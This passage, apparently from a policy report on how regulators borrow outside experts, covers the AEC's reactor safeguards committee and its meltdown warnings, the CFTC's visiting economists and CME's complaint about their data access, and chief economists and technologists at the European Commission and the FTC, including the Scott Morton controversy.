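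The committee began with a related danger, a burst in the steel pressure vessel that holds a reactor's core. A burst could release all the cooling water and disable the safety systems. On November 24, 1965, the committee wrote to AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg that this was very unlikely but that manufacturers should inspect vessels better and design reactors to limit the consequences. The AEC published the letter with its own statement that its research program already addressed such issues. One industry representative complained that companies always had to prove things while committee members could "just think, opine."

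The regulatory staff acted on part of this advice. In August 1967, after working with the committee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it issued detailed criteria for making and inspecting vessels. The engineering society responsible for the industry's code objected, but later adopted some of the criteria. By July 1968 most committee members thought that manufacturing and inspection had improved substantially. They saw less progress on designs that could survive a burst vessel.

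Core meltdown was a harder problem. David Okrent, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, chaired the committee in 1966 and later became a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. For *On the History of the Evolution of Light Water Reactor Safety*, written in about 1978, he searched minutes and letters to find out when experts first realized that a full meltdown in a large reactor would probably breach the containment. According to a review of his later book from the American Nuclear Society, minutes from November 1965 still described meltdown and containment breach as independent events. By June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing what would happen if a large amount of molten fuel entered the containment.

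That month the committee questioned Commonwealth Edison and General Electric about Dresden III, a reactor planned for Illinois. Members had expected an easy review because the reactor was identical to one they had already accepted. But the companies could not explain how the plant would cope with a melted core. The committee delayed its decision on Dresden III and on Indian Point II, a still larger reactor planned for New York. General Electric then added another emergency cooling system. Westinghouse, which was to build Indian Point II, offered two independent systems and a water-cooled device to catch molten fuel, although it did not consider the device a proven safeguard.

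The committee agreed to accept both reactors and to send Seaborg a strongly worded letter. In their August draft, Okrent and two colleagues called for better emergency cooling, and for reactors that could withstand a meltdown even if the cooling failed. They wanted major progress within two years. On September 8, 1966, the commissioners asked the committee to withhold the letter because they feared it would alarm the public and harm the industry. Seaborg offered to appoint a task force instead. Several members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee gave way. In October it sent a milder letter that put meltdown and emergency cooling at the top of a list of research priorities.

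The 1957 law required the committee to publish its reports on particular reactors, but members could still agree to keep a general warning in draft. They had also given up their strongest means of pressure by approving the two applications.

William Ergen, an Oak Ridge scientist and former committee member, led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from AEC-funded laboratories and research institutions. Ergen warned the committee that this mix might make the report too optimistic. The AEC had asked for a report in about two months but published it a year later, in October 1967. The task force acknowledged in the report that a meltdown could breach the containment, which no official body had told the public before. It also concluded that existing emergency cooling was reliable enough. The AEC issued a press release that revealed none of the findings and removed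 the report's usual catalog number, which made copies harder to obtain.

The committee told Seaborg in February 1968 that the task force had offered few ideas for better designs. By then safety work had shifted toward preventing meltdown, because people could no longer count on the containment to hold. Companies installed better cooling systems in new plants. At Okrent's suggestion, the regulatory staff also told owners of older plants, some of which had almost no emergency cooling, to review their systems as a top priority.

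In the early 1970s, scientists with no official role took up the argument when a small group from the Union of Concerned Scientists asked for a public hearing on the Pilgrim reactor, near Boston. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, an account of their campaign, notes that the safeguards committee and the AEC's own officials had called distance from cities the most important protection against an accident. The AEC adopted binding standards for emergency cooling at the end of 1973, after long public hearings.

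### Where the staff's competence came from

While the committee was making these arguments, the AEC was building a permanent regulatory staff. In 1955 Price wanted a few people with enough technical knowledge "to understand what the people outside are saying." By 1960 he had 13 engineers and two physicists reviewing reactors, with one or two people responsible for each application. The reviewers could consult AEC specialists in fields such as earthquakes and weather. They wrote their own analysis of each reactor and sent it to the committee before its final meeting. In March 1961 the AEC made Price its director of regulation, reporting directly to the commissioners instead of to the manager who also ran the promotional programs.

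The staff soon reached its own conclusions, and the part-time experts were not always the more cautious side. In 1964 the staff opposed a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, partly because nobody could test the utility's protection against earthquakes. The committee disagreed, arguing that engineers could rely on physics and sound principles where tests were impossible. In 1966 the staff was less worried than the committee about meltdown, but it opposed reactors near cities more firmly. It also judged the task force's report too optimistic, because existing tests did not prove that emergency cooling would work.

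Some of the staff's ability came from the committee. Teller's way of imagining accidents became the basis of the reports that the staff reviewed, and the committee put pressure vessels and meltdown on its agenda. The staff were probably also more careful because they knew experienced scientists would read every analysis. There is little sign, however, that members trained the staff directly. No comparable US agency regulated reactors without such a committee, so the size of the committee's effect is a matter of judgment.

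Permanent posts probably mattered more, since they let the same people review one reactor after another. Price led the work from 1954 into the late 1960s. Research money also mattered. The AEC's spending on reactor safety research rose from about $24 million in fiscal 1963 to an estimated $35.4 million in fiscal 1966, although the committee thought much of it went to tests with little bearing on large reactors. A division whose main job was developing reactors controlled this budget, and the regulatory staff complained that they had too little say in it.

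Three advisory groups pressed the AEC to improve its safety research in 1965, but their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent reviews would have been. Manson Benedict, an MIT professor who had been one of the safeguards committee's more cautious members in 1956, chaired the subcommittee that reviewed the research for one group and served on another. The pool of experts was small, and the same people tended to advise the AEC in several roles.

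The 1957 law made the AEC more open but did not by itself give its staff technical skill. Fees cannot explain the early growth either, because Congress did not require the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it licensed until 1990. A government that appoints an expert panel on AI could likewise expect hard questions from it, but would still need its own staff to follow them up.

The shortage of experts also helped keep promotion and regulation in one agency. In 1956 Price and the AEC's chief lawyer argued that good engineers would not join a body that only regulated, and that regulators needed daily contact with the AEC's scientists. Walker shows that, under this arrangement, commissioners and other divisions worried that strict regulation would slow the growth of nuclear power, and the regulatory staff felt caught between them and the safeguards committee.

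In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress separated the job of regulating reactors from the job of promoting them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with its own office for safety research, so regulators no longer depended on the people promoting reactors for research. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) moved to the new agency with its legal duties unchanged (Nourbakhsh 2023, *The enduring legacy of ACRS*). The split would have been much riskier in 1956, when the NRC's predecessor had few regulators to transfer.

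### The committee and the 2025 executive order

The committee remained a part-time body. Under the current U.S. Code, the NRC appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms and pays them by the day. They review safety studies and license applications, and advise on reactor hazards and proposed safety standards. An NRC description that predates the latest changes also lists reviews the committee starts on its own initiative, advice on radiation protection and regular reports on the agency's research.

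Members can serve for many years. Starr (1982), reviewing Okrent's book in *Fission Decisions*, noted that Okrent had served on the committee longer than anyone else. Long service gives the NRC more continuity than rotating staff would, but it also gives a few people lasting influence.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, that told the NRC to reduce the personnel and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires. It also limited the committee's licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy." The NRC confirms on its page about the committee that the committee is carrying out the order.

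Because the committee is established by statute, an executive order cannot abolish it. But the statute sets a maximum number of members and no minimum, so the government can shrink the committee without asking Congress. It is also unclear how far members can still start their own reviews. In the 1960s, members raised the dangers of burst vessels and meltdown by looking beyond the particular reactor they were reviewing. The law still requires the committee to advise on the hazards of existing and proposed reactors, which could cover such warnings, but a smaller committee would have less time to develop them.

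In 1961 the AEC asked Congress to relieve the committee of routine work so that it could concentrate on broad safety principles, because the AEC's own staff was becoming able to review individual reactors. Congressional staff agreed that the committee should focus on important or new questions, but wanted a full-time technical board to replace it in checking the regulators' work. Congress approved a weaker version of the board in 1962, but kept the committee's review of the initial construction permit and operating license for each reactor.

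The 2025 order narrows outside review and cuts the NRC's own staff, although it allows some functions, including the licensing of new reactors, to grow. It also requires the agency to rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months, by November 2026. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* tracks that work. Permanent staff must now revise the rules while judging new reactor designs, with less help from the outside experts whose questions shaped the earlier rules.

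## Visiting economists at the US derivatives regulator

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or a stock index. It let university economists analyze confidential records of individual firms' trades and publish the results. The economists therefore saw more of companies' private business than the outside experts on reactor safety, who judged designs that companies had submitted to the government. In December 2012 an exchange operator complained about the economists' access. The CFTC stopped the research after a two-day review, and more than a year later it had still not cleared most of the papers waiting for publication.

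### Professors on contract

The CFTC has supported economic research almost continuously since 1976. The CFTC's *Semiannual Report of the Office of the Inspector General* (2014) counted more than 100 papers on how futures markets work from the agency's Office of the Chief Economist. Economists published them under their own names, with a note that the views were not the commission's. Their job descriptions included presenting papers at conferences and contributing to the academic literature.

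Professors worked with the CFTC while keeping their university posts. Its staff biographies from 2012 include Michel Robe of American University, who had worked with the chief economist's office since 2006, and Raymond Fishe of the University of Richmond, who had consulted for it since 2009. Fishe also advised on new rules and supported enforcement investigations. Andrei Kirilenko joined the CFTC in 2008 after twelve years at the International Monetary Fund and became chief economist in December 2010. Two years later the office had about 39 economists, including visitors.

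The outsiders who studied high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell very rapidly, generally worked under contracts with the CFTC, not on IPA assignments. This let the CFTC use doctoral students, whom the IPA rules largely exclude. One of them, Adam Clark-Joseph of Harvard, used the commission's records of electronic messages to study high-frequency traders' strategies.

Their most visible early work was on the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Kirilenko and three co-authors, including Albert Kyle of the University of Maryland, used CFTC records of trading in a stock index future on that day and the three days before it. The records showed the account numbers behind each trade and which side had initiated it. In a December 2010 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six types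 to see what each type did as prices fell. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. These traders took the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved, which left slower traders with worse prices. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, drew on the preliminary results in their joint report, published less than five months after the crash.

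Economists without access to the CFTC's records could not have done this work, because no public data set identified high-frequency trading firms. It is less clear whether the CFTC's permanent staff could have done it without visitors, since Kirilenko was an author. But three of the four authors did at least part of their work under contract, so the visitors supplied much of the labor.

### How 85 high-frequency firms made money

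Kirilenko next studied how much high-frequency traders earned and from whom, with Matthew Baron of Princeton and Jonathan Brogaard of the University of Washington. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) used the CFTC's record of every regular trade in the E-mini S&P 500 future from August 2010 to August 2012, excluding the four months of each year in which the main contract expired. Each contract was worth about $50,000 in 2010. One trader's gain on the contract is another's loss, and it trades only on CME Group's electronic exchange, so the researchers could see both sides of every trade.

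They identified high-frequency traders by their behavior, not by how firms described themselves. A firm had to trade more than 5,000 contracts on a typical day, finish the day holding less than 5 percent of the volume it had traded, and keep swings in its holdings during the day below 10 percent of that volume. They dropped firms that were active on fewer than ten days in a month, which left 85 firms. They then measured how often each firm initiated a trade instead of waiting for someone to accept its offer. They called firms that initiated more than 60 percent of their volume aggressive and firms that initiated less than 20 percent passive.

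The median firm had an annual Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, of 4.3, far above the long-run ratio of a stock index fund. After adjustment for common market risks, the average aggressive firm earned 90.67 percent a year and the average passive firm 23.22 percent. Aggressive firms took about 45 percent of their revenue from other high-frequency traders. A few firms earned most of the money throughout the two years. New firms earned less and were more likely to leave. The paper concluded that firms had strong reasons to spend money on tiny gains in speed.

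The results were only partly unfavorable to the industry. High-frequency traders cost other investors only 0.22 basis points, or about $1.10 on a $50,000 contract. The firms' returns also did not account for the costs of staff and computer systems. But they were calculated as if firms had put up the full value of their contracts. The exchange required only about a tenth of that, so the return on the money firms actually committed was probably several times higher.

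An earlier draft, covering one month, drew more attention. High-frequency firms made $23 million that month, according to IR Impact's *Retail investors lose most in trade with high-frequency traders, study shows* (2012). Most of it came from a group classified as opportunistic traders. Advisor.ca's *High-speed traders take profits from investors* (2012) repeated a figure from The New York Times, an average profit of up to $5.05 each time a high-frequency firm traded with a small investor.

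### CME's complaint

The CFTC's lawyers had cleared the paper for release on September 27, 2012, and its authors presented it at a Bank of Canada workshop on October 25. The newspaper coverage came in early December, and that month two lawyers at Skadden Arps wrote to the CFTC's general counsel on behalf of CME. *Big Wall Street Law Firm, Skadden Arps, Wants Academics to Stop Snooping* (Martens, 2013) reports that they wanted to know how confidential trading data had reached academics whom the CFTC did not directly employ, and that they raised concerns about Kirilenko by name. Reuters later obtained the letter under freedom of information law. Themis Trading's *The Influence Of The For Profit Exchanges* (2013), a blog post critical of high-frequency trading, quotes the lawyers' statement that a number of CME's customers were worried about data going to people outside the commission.

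CME had a commercial interest, since the average firm in the study traded 36,000 contracts a day on its exchange. Its legal argument relied on the Commodity Exchange Act, which forbids the CFTC to disclose traders' positions or trade secrets. CME alleged that readers could work out firms' strategies from the published research.

After two days of review, the CFTC's managers shut down the research program, banned publishing or presenting any of the office's papers, and limited data access to full-time employees. Bloomberg's *Academic Use of CFTC's Private Derivatives Data Investigated* (2013) quotes the commission's explanation in March that it had found problems with how it brought academics in, and with their status, system access and paperwork. The commission had not confirmed any improper disclosure. Kirilenko had left for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by then, but the CFTC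 had announced his departure in June 2012, six months before the complaint.

### What went wrong and what nobody proved

In January 2013 the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, asked the agency's inspector general to investigate. In the final report, released on February 21, 2014, the inspector general's office found errors in the appointment papers of employees, consultants and contractors in the chief economist's office, but described them as administrative. Federal rulings indicated that an agency can, and usually should, retroactively approve work done under a faulty appointment. Managers had checked only the economists' appointment papers, so nobody knew whether other divisions had made the same mistakes.

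Access to the data was lawful, because the Act requires the CFTC to run a research and information program, and the inspector general concluded that confidential data could serve that purpose. The fault was that the CFTC lacked adequate controls on how people used the data or whether they took it away, possibly across the whole agency.

The CFTC already required clearance for publication before the complaint, and it had cleared both the Flash Crash paper and the study of the 85 firms. The Flash Crash draft had gone to the commission's lawyers, enforcement staff and market overseers. The new procedure was much slower. Of 24 papers waiting in February 2013, the CFTC had released three by October and four more by the time of the inspector general's report a year later. Some of the delayed papers contained no protected data. The CFTC cleared the study of the 85 firms for the second time on February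 19, 2014, almost 17 months after the first.

The inspector general found no instance of misuse or illegal disclosure, but this did not clear the researchers, because without controls on the data nobody could show that they had not misused it. Themis Trading described the outcome more favorably to the researchers in *Good Data Bad Data Part II* (2014), saying that no one had broken the laws protecting the data. It also reported that CFTC managers disputed some of the findings and denied ever really shutting the program down, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's own announcement that it had suspended the program.

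### The right to publish and the duty of secrecy

Universities hire and promote economists largely on their publications, so a professor who cannot publish gains little from working at a regulator. The inspector general called published research "the coin of the realm in academia" and warned that the CFTC might be cutting itself off from academics' future help. Publishing is difficult for the CFTC because firms are legally required to give it their trading records. Martens suggested replacing each firm's name with a number, which would help, but readers might still recognize a firm that traded in an unusual way by combining the results with public information.

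In *Restricting Access to Regulatory Data* (2013), the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group made up mostly of finance and law professors, proposed restricting only recent data. It argued that old records can explain how a market works without revealing what traders are doing now. It warned that regulators who banned publication would be unable to recruit people skilled enough to analyze the data.

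The inspector general recommended tighter data controls and a shorter review, and later advised fixed deadlines. Together with the committee's proposal and the faults in this case, these suggest what a visitor's contract should have settled:

- **Status.** The visitor signs before seeing any data. The contract states whether the person is an employee, consultant or contractor, and imposes the same duty of secrecy that permanent staff have.
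- **Access.** The contract names the project and the data sets. The visitor works only on the agency's systems, which log each use, and access ends on a set date.
- **Clearance.** A named office checks whether a paper reveals a firm's identity or trade secrets, and nothing else. It has a fixed deadline and a written rule on how many firms must stand behind each published figure.
- **Age of data.** Papers use records old enough that the strategies in them are out of date.
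- **Complaints.** An objection to one paper pauses that paper, not the whole program, and an earlier clearance stands unless new evidence appears.

CME might have objected to any outsider seeing its customers' trades, whatever the contracts contained. But the CFTC could have told the exchange immediately who had access and on what terms.

Other financial regulators also host academics but publish less about how those visits work. Fishe was a visiting academic scholar at the SEC before consulting for the CFTC, and another CFTC economist had been a visiting scholar at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The CFTC's decision may have discouraged such work elsewhere. One professor told Themis Trading anonymously that similar research had stalled at the SEC, and that some young professors could not publish their results and had trouble finding jobs. This single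 account cannot show how widespread the problem was.

### The research office after the shutdown

The visitors had done useful work quickly, but the CFTC had not built an office that could continue it without them. The CFTC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2016) estimates that the number of economists in the chief economist's office, including visitors, fell from 39 in December 2012 to 11 in January 2014. Kirilenko and his co-authors wrote that they could not directly estimate how much high-frequency traders cost slower market makers, because the CFTC had cut off academic access to the data.

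The CFTC began to bring academics back in December 2013. In fiscal 2015 the chief economist had $200,000 to hire outside academics but spent it on other things. By January 2016 the visiting program had still not fully restarted, although the chief economist expected eight more outside economists within months. The inspector general also found that the office had restricted research on position limits, which cap how many contracts a trader may hold. The CFTC was then considering new limits. Its chairman, Timothy Massad, denied censorship and said the reason was priorities, not politics, according to Risk.net's *Massad denies silencing position limits analysis*.

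In 2017 the CFTC's inspector general was still urging it to encourage long-term academic research. *CFTC Inspector General says not enough cost-benefit analysis on uncleared swaps margin* (Powell, 2017) describes a review that concluded the commission had not studied the costs and benefits of a 2015 rule closely enough. The shortage of economists may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

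The visiting economists' independence from industry held up better than the commission's. Academic economists can earn consulting income from the industries they study, but the regulator supplied the data, so trading firms could not choose what the researchers saw. The commission then suspended all publications by its economists after a complaint from a company it regulated. The suspension did not follow a change of government or chairman, so a program that borrows experts can collapse even when the politics are stable.

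By 2020 the office's *Mission Statement* again included sharing its research with the public, and the CFTC's public list of research papers includes the study of the 85 firms. Staff biographies archived in 2025 show economists with journal publications and a senior lawyer who has worked in the office since 2015, whose presence may make it easier to settle confidentiality questions early. A report from the CFTC Office of Inspector General (2026) still includes the office among the commission's divisions. Coinlive, citing the inspector general, reports that the commission's full-time staff fell from about 708 at the end of fiscal 2024 to about 556 a year later.

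## Academic economists and technologists at competition authorities

Competition authorities decide whether companies may merge and whether dominant companies have broken the law. The companies hold most of the evidence and can hire leading economists to interpret it, so the authorities have borrowed professors too. The European Commission, which enforces competition law for the European Union, appointed a professor for a fixed term to lead a permanent team. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices both competition and consumer protection, gave a series of technologists a senior title but no permanent office to run until 2023.

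### A professor with a permanent team

In 2002 an EU court overturned three European Commission decisions to block mergers, partly because the Commission had too little evidence for its claims about how the mergers would harm competition. In July 2003 the Commission created the post of chief competition economist and appointed Lars-Hendrik Röller, who started that September. *The Origins of the Chief Economist Team* (Lowe, 2018), by Philip Lowe, who ran the competition department at the time, explains that the idea was older than the court defeats. American critics had pointed out that both US competition agencies had chief economists with teams, while the Commission seemed to have no economists at all. This was unfair, since many of its staff had economics degrees. Lowe also wanted the new post to show the court that the Commission had listened.

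The Commission limited the appointment to three years to protect the chief economist's independence and academic integrity. Lowe counted five chief economists in the first fifteen years and said that the Commission had kept to the limit, but it made an exception for Damien Neven. He took over from Röller in 2006 and stayed until late 2010 to provide continuity during the economic crisis, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010), a law firm's newsletter. The rule has since loosened. The Commission can extend the three-year mandate of the present chief economist, Emanuele Tarantino, by up to two years, according to LexBlog (2024). A professor who will soon return to a university has little to gain from pleasing a commissioner, but a short term also means that the chief economist will soon be looking for other work, which may be at a consultancy that advises companies.

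The chief economist advises on methods, general policy and individual cases, including the statistical analysis in the most complex ones. "My role is not to make final decisions," Röller said in Institutional Investor's *Mario Monti adds more firepower*. Some officials in the department worried about how independent the new team would be of the people running investigations. Under the compromise Lowe describes, the chief economist could lend economists to a case, where the case manager would set their work, but could still give a separate opinion on how the investigation was going or how it should end.

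Officials also discussed whether to share these opinions outside the Commission, and settled on discretion. An overruled chief economist therefore has less leverage than the US reactor safety committee, whose reports on particular reactors had to be public. Careful economic analysis also takes time. Lowe remembered one chief economist telling the commissioner that six more months with the bidding data would solve a case.

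Röller began with ten economists. By 2023 the team had around 30, according to a letter from campaign groups, the Balanced Economy Project's *Regarding the possible move of Chief Economist Pierre Régibeau to Compass Lexecon*. An organization chart from the European Commission (2026) shows two economics units under the chief economist, each with its own head. This structure kept the team running when the Commission had no chief economist from August 2023 to the autumn of 2024. Lluís Saurí, an official in the department, led the team for more than a year. Staff also move between the economics team and the rest of the department. Annemiek Wilpshaar now heads one of the economics units, and the program for the team's anniversary conference, the European Commission's *CET 20 Years*, listed her as head of a unit for digital mergers.

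It is harder to say how much the economists changed the Commission's decisions. Neven could point to merger cases such as Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems, but Jones Day observed that the chief economist does not take part in every case. Lowe credits the team with a cultural change in which even the lawyers began to talk easily about theories of harm and wrongful prohibitions. He had helped create the chief economist's post, so he was not a neutral judge.

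Bernhardt and Dewenter (2024), in *The Impact of the More Economic Approach*, studied the wider shift toward economics by analyzing the text of 6,245 merger decisions from 1990 to 2019. After the EU reformed its merger law in 2004, the decisions used more economic vocabulary and referred less to dominance, the older legal concept. The legal changes affected how long reviews took, but they found no effect on how often the European Commission prohibited a merger.

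In *EU Merger Policy after the 2004 Reform*, Mini looked only at mergers between competitors and did find a difference. The Commission still challenged almost every merger that would create a monopoly or near-monopoly, and almost none in markets with many small firms, but it challenged fewer mergers than before in the cases between these extremes. Both results can be true, because the Commission often challenges a merger and then accepts changes to the deal instead of prohibiting it.

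Neither study can separate the chief economist's effect from that of the new merger law, which came into force less than a year after the post was created. They also cannot show whether the Commission's decisions improved, since a fall in challenges could mean that it made fewer mistakes or that it allowed more harmful mergers. The chief economist's team changed how the Commission argues its cases, but the team's effect on outcomes is uncertain.

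The US Justice Department, which shares competition enforcement with the FTC, has also appointed professors as chief economist of its Antitrust Division. Susan Athey of Stanford held the post under the Biden administration on an IPA assignment, as Cui and colleagues note. Fiona Scott Morton of Yale held it in 2011 and 2012, according to Bruegel's *Fiona M. Scott Morton*, and the Commission later chose her for the equivalent post in Brussels.

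### The FTC's lone technologists

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been a part-time consultant to the FTC, started full-time as its first chief technologist in January 2011. In Computerwoche's *FTC chief technologist Felten urges techies to enter, influence government*, he described the job as advising the chairman on technology policy and acting as the agency's ambassador to the technical world, with no operational role.

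Few of his successors stayed long. Going by the dates in an FTC biography of Lorrie Cranor, a later chief technologist, Steven Bellovin served for about a year, the Harvard privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney for about eight months and Ashkan Soltani for about fifteen. The post was empty for several months between Bellovin and Sweeney.

Neil Chilson, who became the FTC's acting chief technologist in July 2017, told Marketplace (2019) that the job typically went to an academic who stayed for about a year and drew attention to an issue. FTC cases often take many years to investigate and litigate, and Chilson did not think a chief technologist had ever been the main technical expert on one. Staff who needed such an expert hired a specialist in the matter under investigation. Chilson was himself a lawyer with a master's degree in computer science, according to the FTC's *Neil Chilson*, and had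 come from the acting chairman's office.

In her year as chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, Latanya Sweeney started a summer program for research fellows and a blog, according to her account on the website of her Data Privacy Lab. Chief technologists also advised on enforcement, and a well-known professor could explain the agency's concerns to other computer scientists. But a technologist who left after a year could not see a long case through and had no team to hand it to.

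The agency had other technical staff, mostly in its consumer protection bureau. The FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024), a staff report, describes a unit that the bureau set up in 2010 to study mobile phones. The unit grew into an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which studied how smart TVs collect viewing data and how long thieves take to misuse stolen personal information. This office probably contributed more to the FTC's lasting technical skill in the 2010s than the chief technologists did.

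When Marketplace interviewed Chilson in April 2019, the post of FTC chief technologist had been empty for about a year. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) shows it still vacant in January 2020. The vacancy was easy to ignore because no office depended on the chief technologist to lead its work.

### A permanent office for technology

Lina Khan, who became the FTC's chair in 2021, at first brought in more outside academics. ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that her new advisers included two people from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She also appointed John Kwoka, a Northeastern University professor, as her own chief economist to work on merger policy. Stephanie Nguyen, a software designer who had worked at the White House's digital service, became acting chief technologist that October.

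In February 2023 the FTC voted to create an Office of Technology under Nguyen. She told PopSci that technology was changing too quickly for the agency to keep finding expertise case by case (*The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*). The office's staff help lawyers decide what to ask a company, examine the data and documents it hands over, and design remedies. When investigating an online platform, a technologist might ask at what point the company anonymizes personal data, or which inputs its pricing algorithm uses. Nguyen also wanted the office to check companies' claims about AI products, according to The Washington Times (2023).

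The FTC put these technologists in one central office so that they could share methods and move between cases as needs changed. Its staff report acknowledges that technologists permanently assigned to one group of lawyers may develop deeper expertise in one subject. The office mainly seeks people with experience of software, digital products and the companies that make them, so it probably relies less on universities than the old post did.

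The office still exists under the second Trump administration, but Nguyen has left. An FTC web page from January 2026 names Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer, and the FTC's *Bureau Directors* still listed him as acting in May. An office with its own staff is harder to leave idle than a single adviser's post, but it could still have shrunk or lost influence. The FTC's page about the office describes its duties and fields of expertise but doesn't give staff numbers or results.

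The European Commission has also applied its staffing model for economists to technology. *Chief Technology Officer in DG COMP* (2025) advertised a senior post in its competition department on a temporary contract. The Commission chose Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a professor at Imperial College London who leads a laboratory on AI security and privacy, according to MLex's *Former commission adviser to head up EU antitrust watchdog's technology office* (2025). By September 2026 he had a data analysis and technology unit with its own head.

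### The appointment of Fiona Scott Morton

In March 2023 the Commission advertised for a successor to Pierre Régibeau, its chief economist since 2019, and for the first time opened the post to non-EU citizens. Renouveau et Démocratie, a union of EU staff, described what followed in *The procedure for appointing DG COMP's Chief Economist* (2023). Eleven people applied, and three of the four who met the criteria were EU citizens. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, interviewed two of them. On July 11 the Commission appointed Scott Morton, an American who had written widely on competition in digital markets. She was to start in September, on public service leave from Yale, according to Competition Policy International's *Professor Morton Appointed As Chief Competition Economist Of The European Commission*.

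Scott Morton had consulted for Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and the drug companies Pfizer and Sanofi. The Balanced Economy Project's *On the European Commission's next Chief Competition Economist* cites a person close to her who told the Financial Times that her consulting for large technology companies had ended two years earlier. But BNN Bloomberg reported in July that she was serving as Microsoft's economic expert on its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The timing was awkward because the Commission was about to enforce the Digital Markets Act, a new law imposing special duties on the largest online platforms.

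In April, Bloomberg Law reported that the Commission would appoint her. On May 2, six organizations, including the small technology business group DIGITAL SME, asked it not to. The groups objected to her clients, to the sudden change in the nationality rule, and to her views, which they considered too traditional for a Commission that wanted new ways to limit corporate power.

After July 11, the French foreign minister and the leaders of four groups that together held a large majority in the European Parliament asked the Commission to reconsider its choice. In a letter announced in Renew Europe's *The European Commission must defend EU's interests and reverse the decision* (2023), the group leaders asked why the Commission had considered a non-European and linked the choice to Europe's independence in digital industry. One of them, the Green co-leader Philippe Lamberts, later said that the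 Commission had answered his concerns.

To address the conflict of interest, the Commission said Scott Morton would recuse herself for her first two years from any case involving a company she had worked for in the twelve months before she started. Vestager told a parliamentary committee on July 18 that this would affect a handful of cases or fewer, and that a member of the team would advise in Scott Morton's place, according to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager addresses MEPs' concerns about integrity and nationality*. Euronews (2023) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, pointed out that two years was two-thirds of the contract. He also doubted that the United States would hire a European for an equivalent post.

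AFP's *EU competition chief to face MEPs over job for American* (2023) reports that 39 European economists signed an open letter defending her as one of the world's best in her field and a major contributor to thinking on technology regulation. *Economists rally behind Scott Morton as EU's next chief competition economist* (Crofts and Newman, 2023) reports that the signatories included Bengt Holmström, a Nobel laureate. The letter is good evidence of her ability, which even her opponents in Parliament did not question. It is weaker evidence on conflicts of interest, because the signatories came from her own profession, in which Vestager said consulting on the side is common.

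Vestager argued that only the passport distinguished Scott Morton from her predecessor. Régibeau had been a vice president at Charles River Associates, the consultancy where the campaign groups said Scott Morton was a senior consultant. But their clients were different. According to Charles River Associates' *Pierre Régibeau begins role as Chief Economist of DG Competition*, he had worked for the complainants against the technology giants in the Microsoft and Android cases.

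On July 19, five members of the Commission reportedly asked its president to reassess the appointment, and Scott Morton withdrew the same day. Her letter mentioned the controversy over choosing a non-European and the department's need for full political support, but not her consulting. Members of Parliament were divided, and a German Green member called the outcome a bad message to experts elsewhere. The Commission took more than a year to appoint Tarantino, an Italian professor. The competition department later invited Scott Morton to speak at the economics team's anniversary conference.

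The proposed recusals were therefore never tested in practice. *What does the row over EVP Vestager's pick for Chief Economist*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argued that the Commission's rules could have dealt with her consulting, and that the damage came from rejecting her over citizenship. Without the dispute over her nationality, she might well have taken the post, as other economists with consulting careers had done.

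### Hiring people who have worked for the industry

Companies involved in competition cases pay for the same expertise that authorities need. A professor who has helped a company prepare a merger knows what evidence the company holds and how its lawyers present it, but may also share its assumptions or hope to work for it again. Many AI researchers have comparable ties to frontier AI vendors. Agencies have four main ways to deal with such ties, and each has gaps.

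Recusal limited a rotator's job at NSF only slightly, but it could limit a chief economist's more. Vestager and Macron could both have been right about Scott Morton. The few cases she would have had to sit out were a small part of the work of a department that reviews mergers and government subsidies in every industry, but they were likely to be the ones that needed her most. Tommaso Valletti, a former chief economist, thought the team would lose its "thinking head" in such cases. Bruegel's *The unjustified campaign against the nomination of Fiona Scott Morton* quotes him but argues that the other economists could still work on them.

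The Commission's rule was also narrow. It counted only clients from the previous twelve months, so it would not have applied to Apple and Amazon if her work for them had ended two years earlier. It covered cases but not general policy, on which the chief economist also advises, and a new guideline can matter to a former client as much as a single decision. Her stand-in would also have reported to her on everything else. A longer or broader rule would have closed some of these gaps but left her with less to do.

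Recusal is a bigger problem when nobody can replace the recused official. Joshua Wright, a professor at George Mason University, had taken part in research that Google indirectly funded. PYMNTS reports that before joining the FTC as a commissioner, he agreed to stay out of Google cases for two years. The agency was investigating Google at the time and could not give his vote to a colleague. If the FTC's only chief technologist had recused themselves over the same tie, the agency would have had no senior technical adviser on Google cases.

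Disclosure lets others take an expert's ties into account. Vestager said that Scott Morton and the Commission had always been open about her clients. In the European Policy Centre's *After the Scott Morton storm, the fight is on* (2023), Georg Riekeles alleged that she had been less open in her published work, arguing against breaking up companies without stating that large technology firms were paying her, and that some of her research team at Yale had resigned in protest. Disclosure helps readers of a published paper, who can check the argument. It helps the public much less when an expert advises an agency confidentially, since outsiders cannot see the advice. Disclosure also does not settle how much a tie should count, and critics who already had a list of Scott Morton's clients used it to oppose her.

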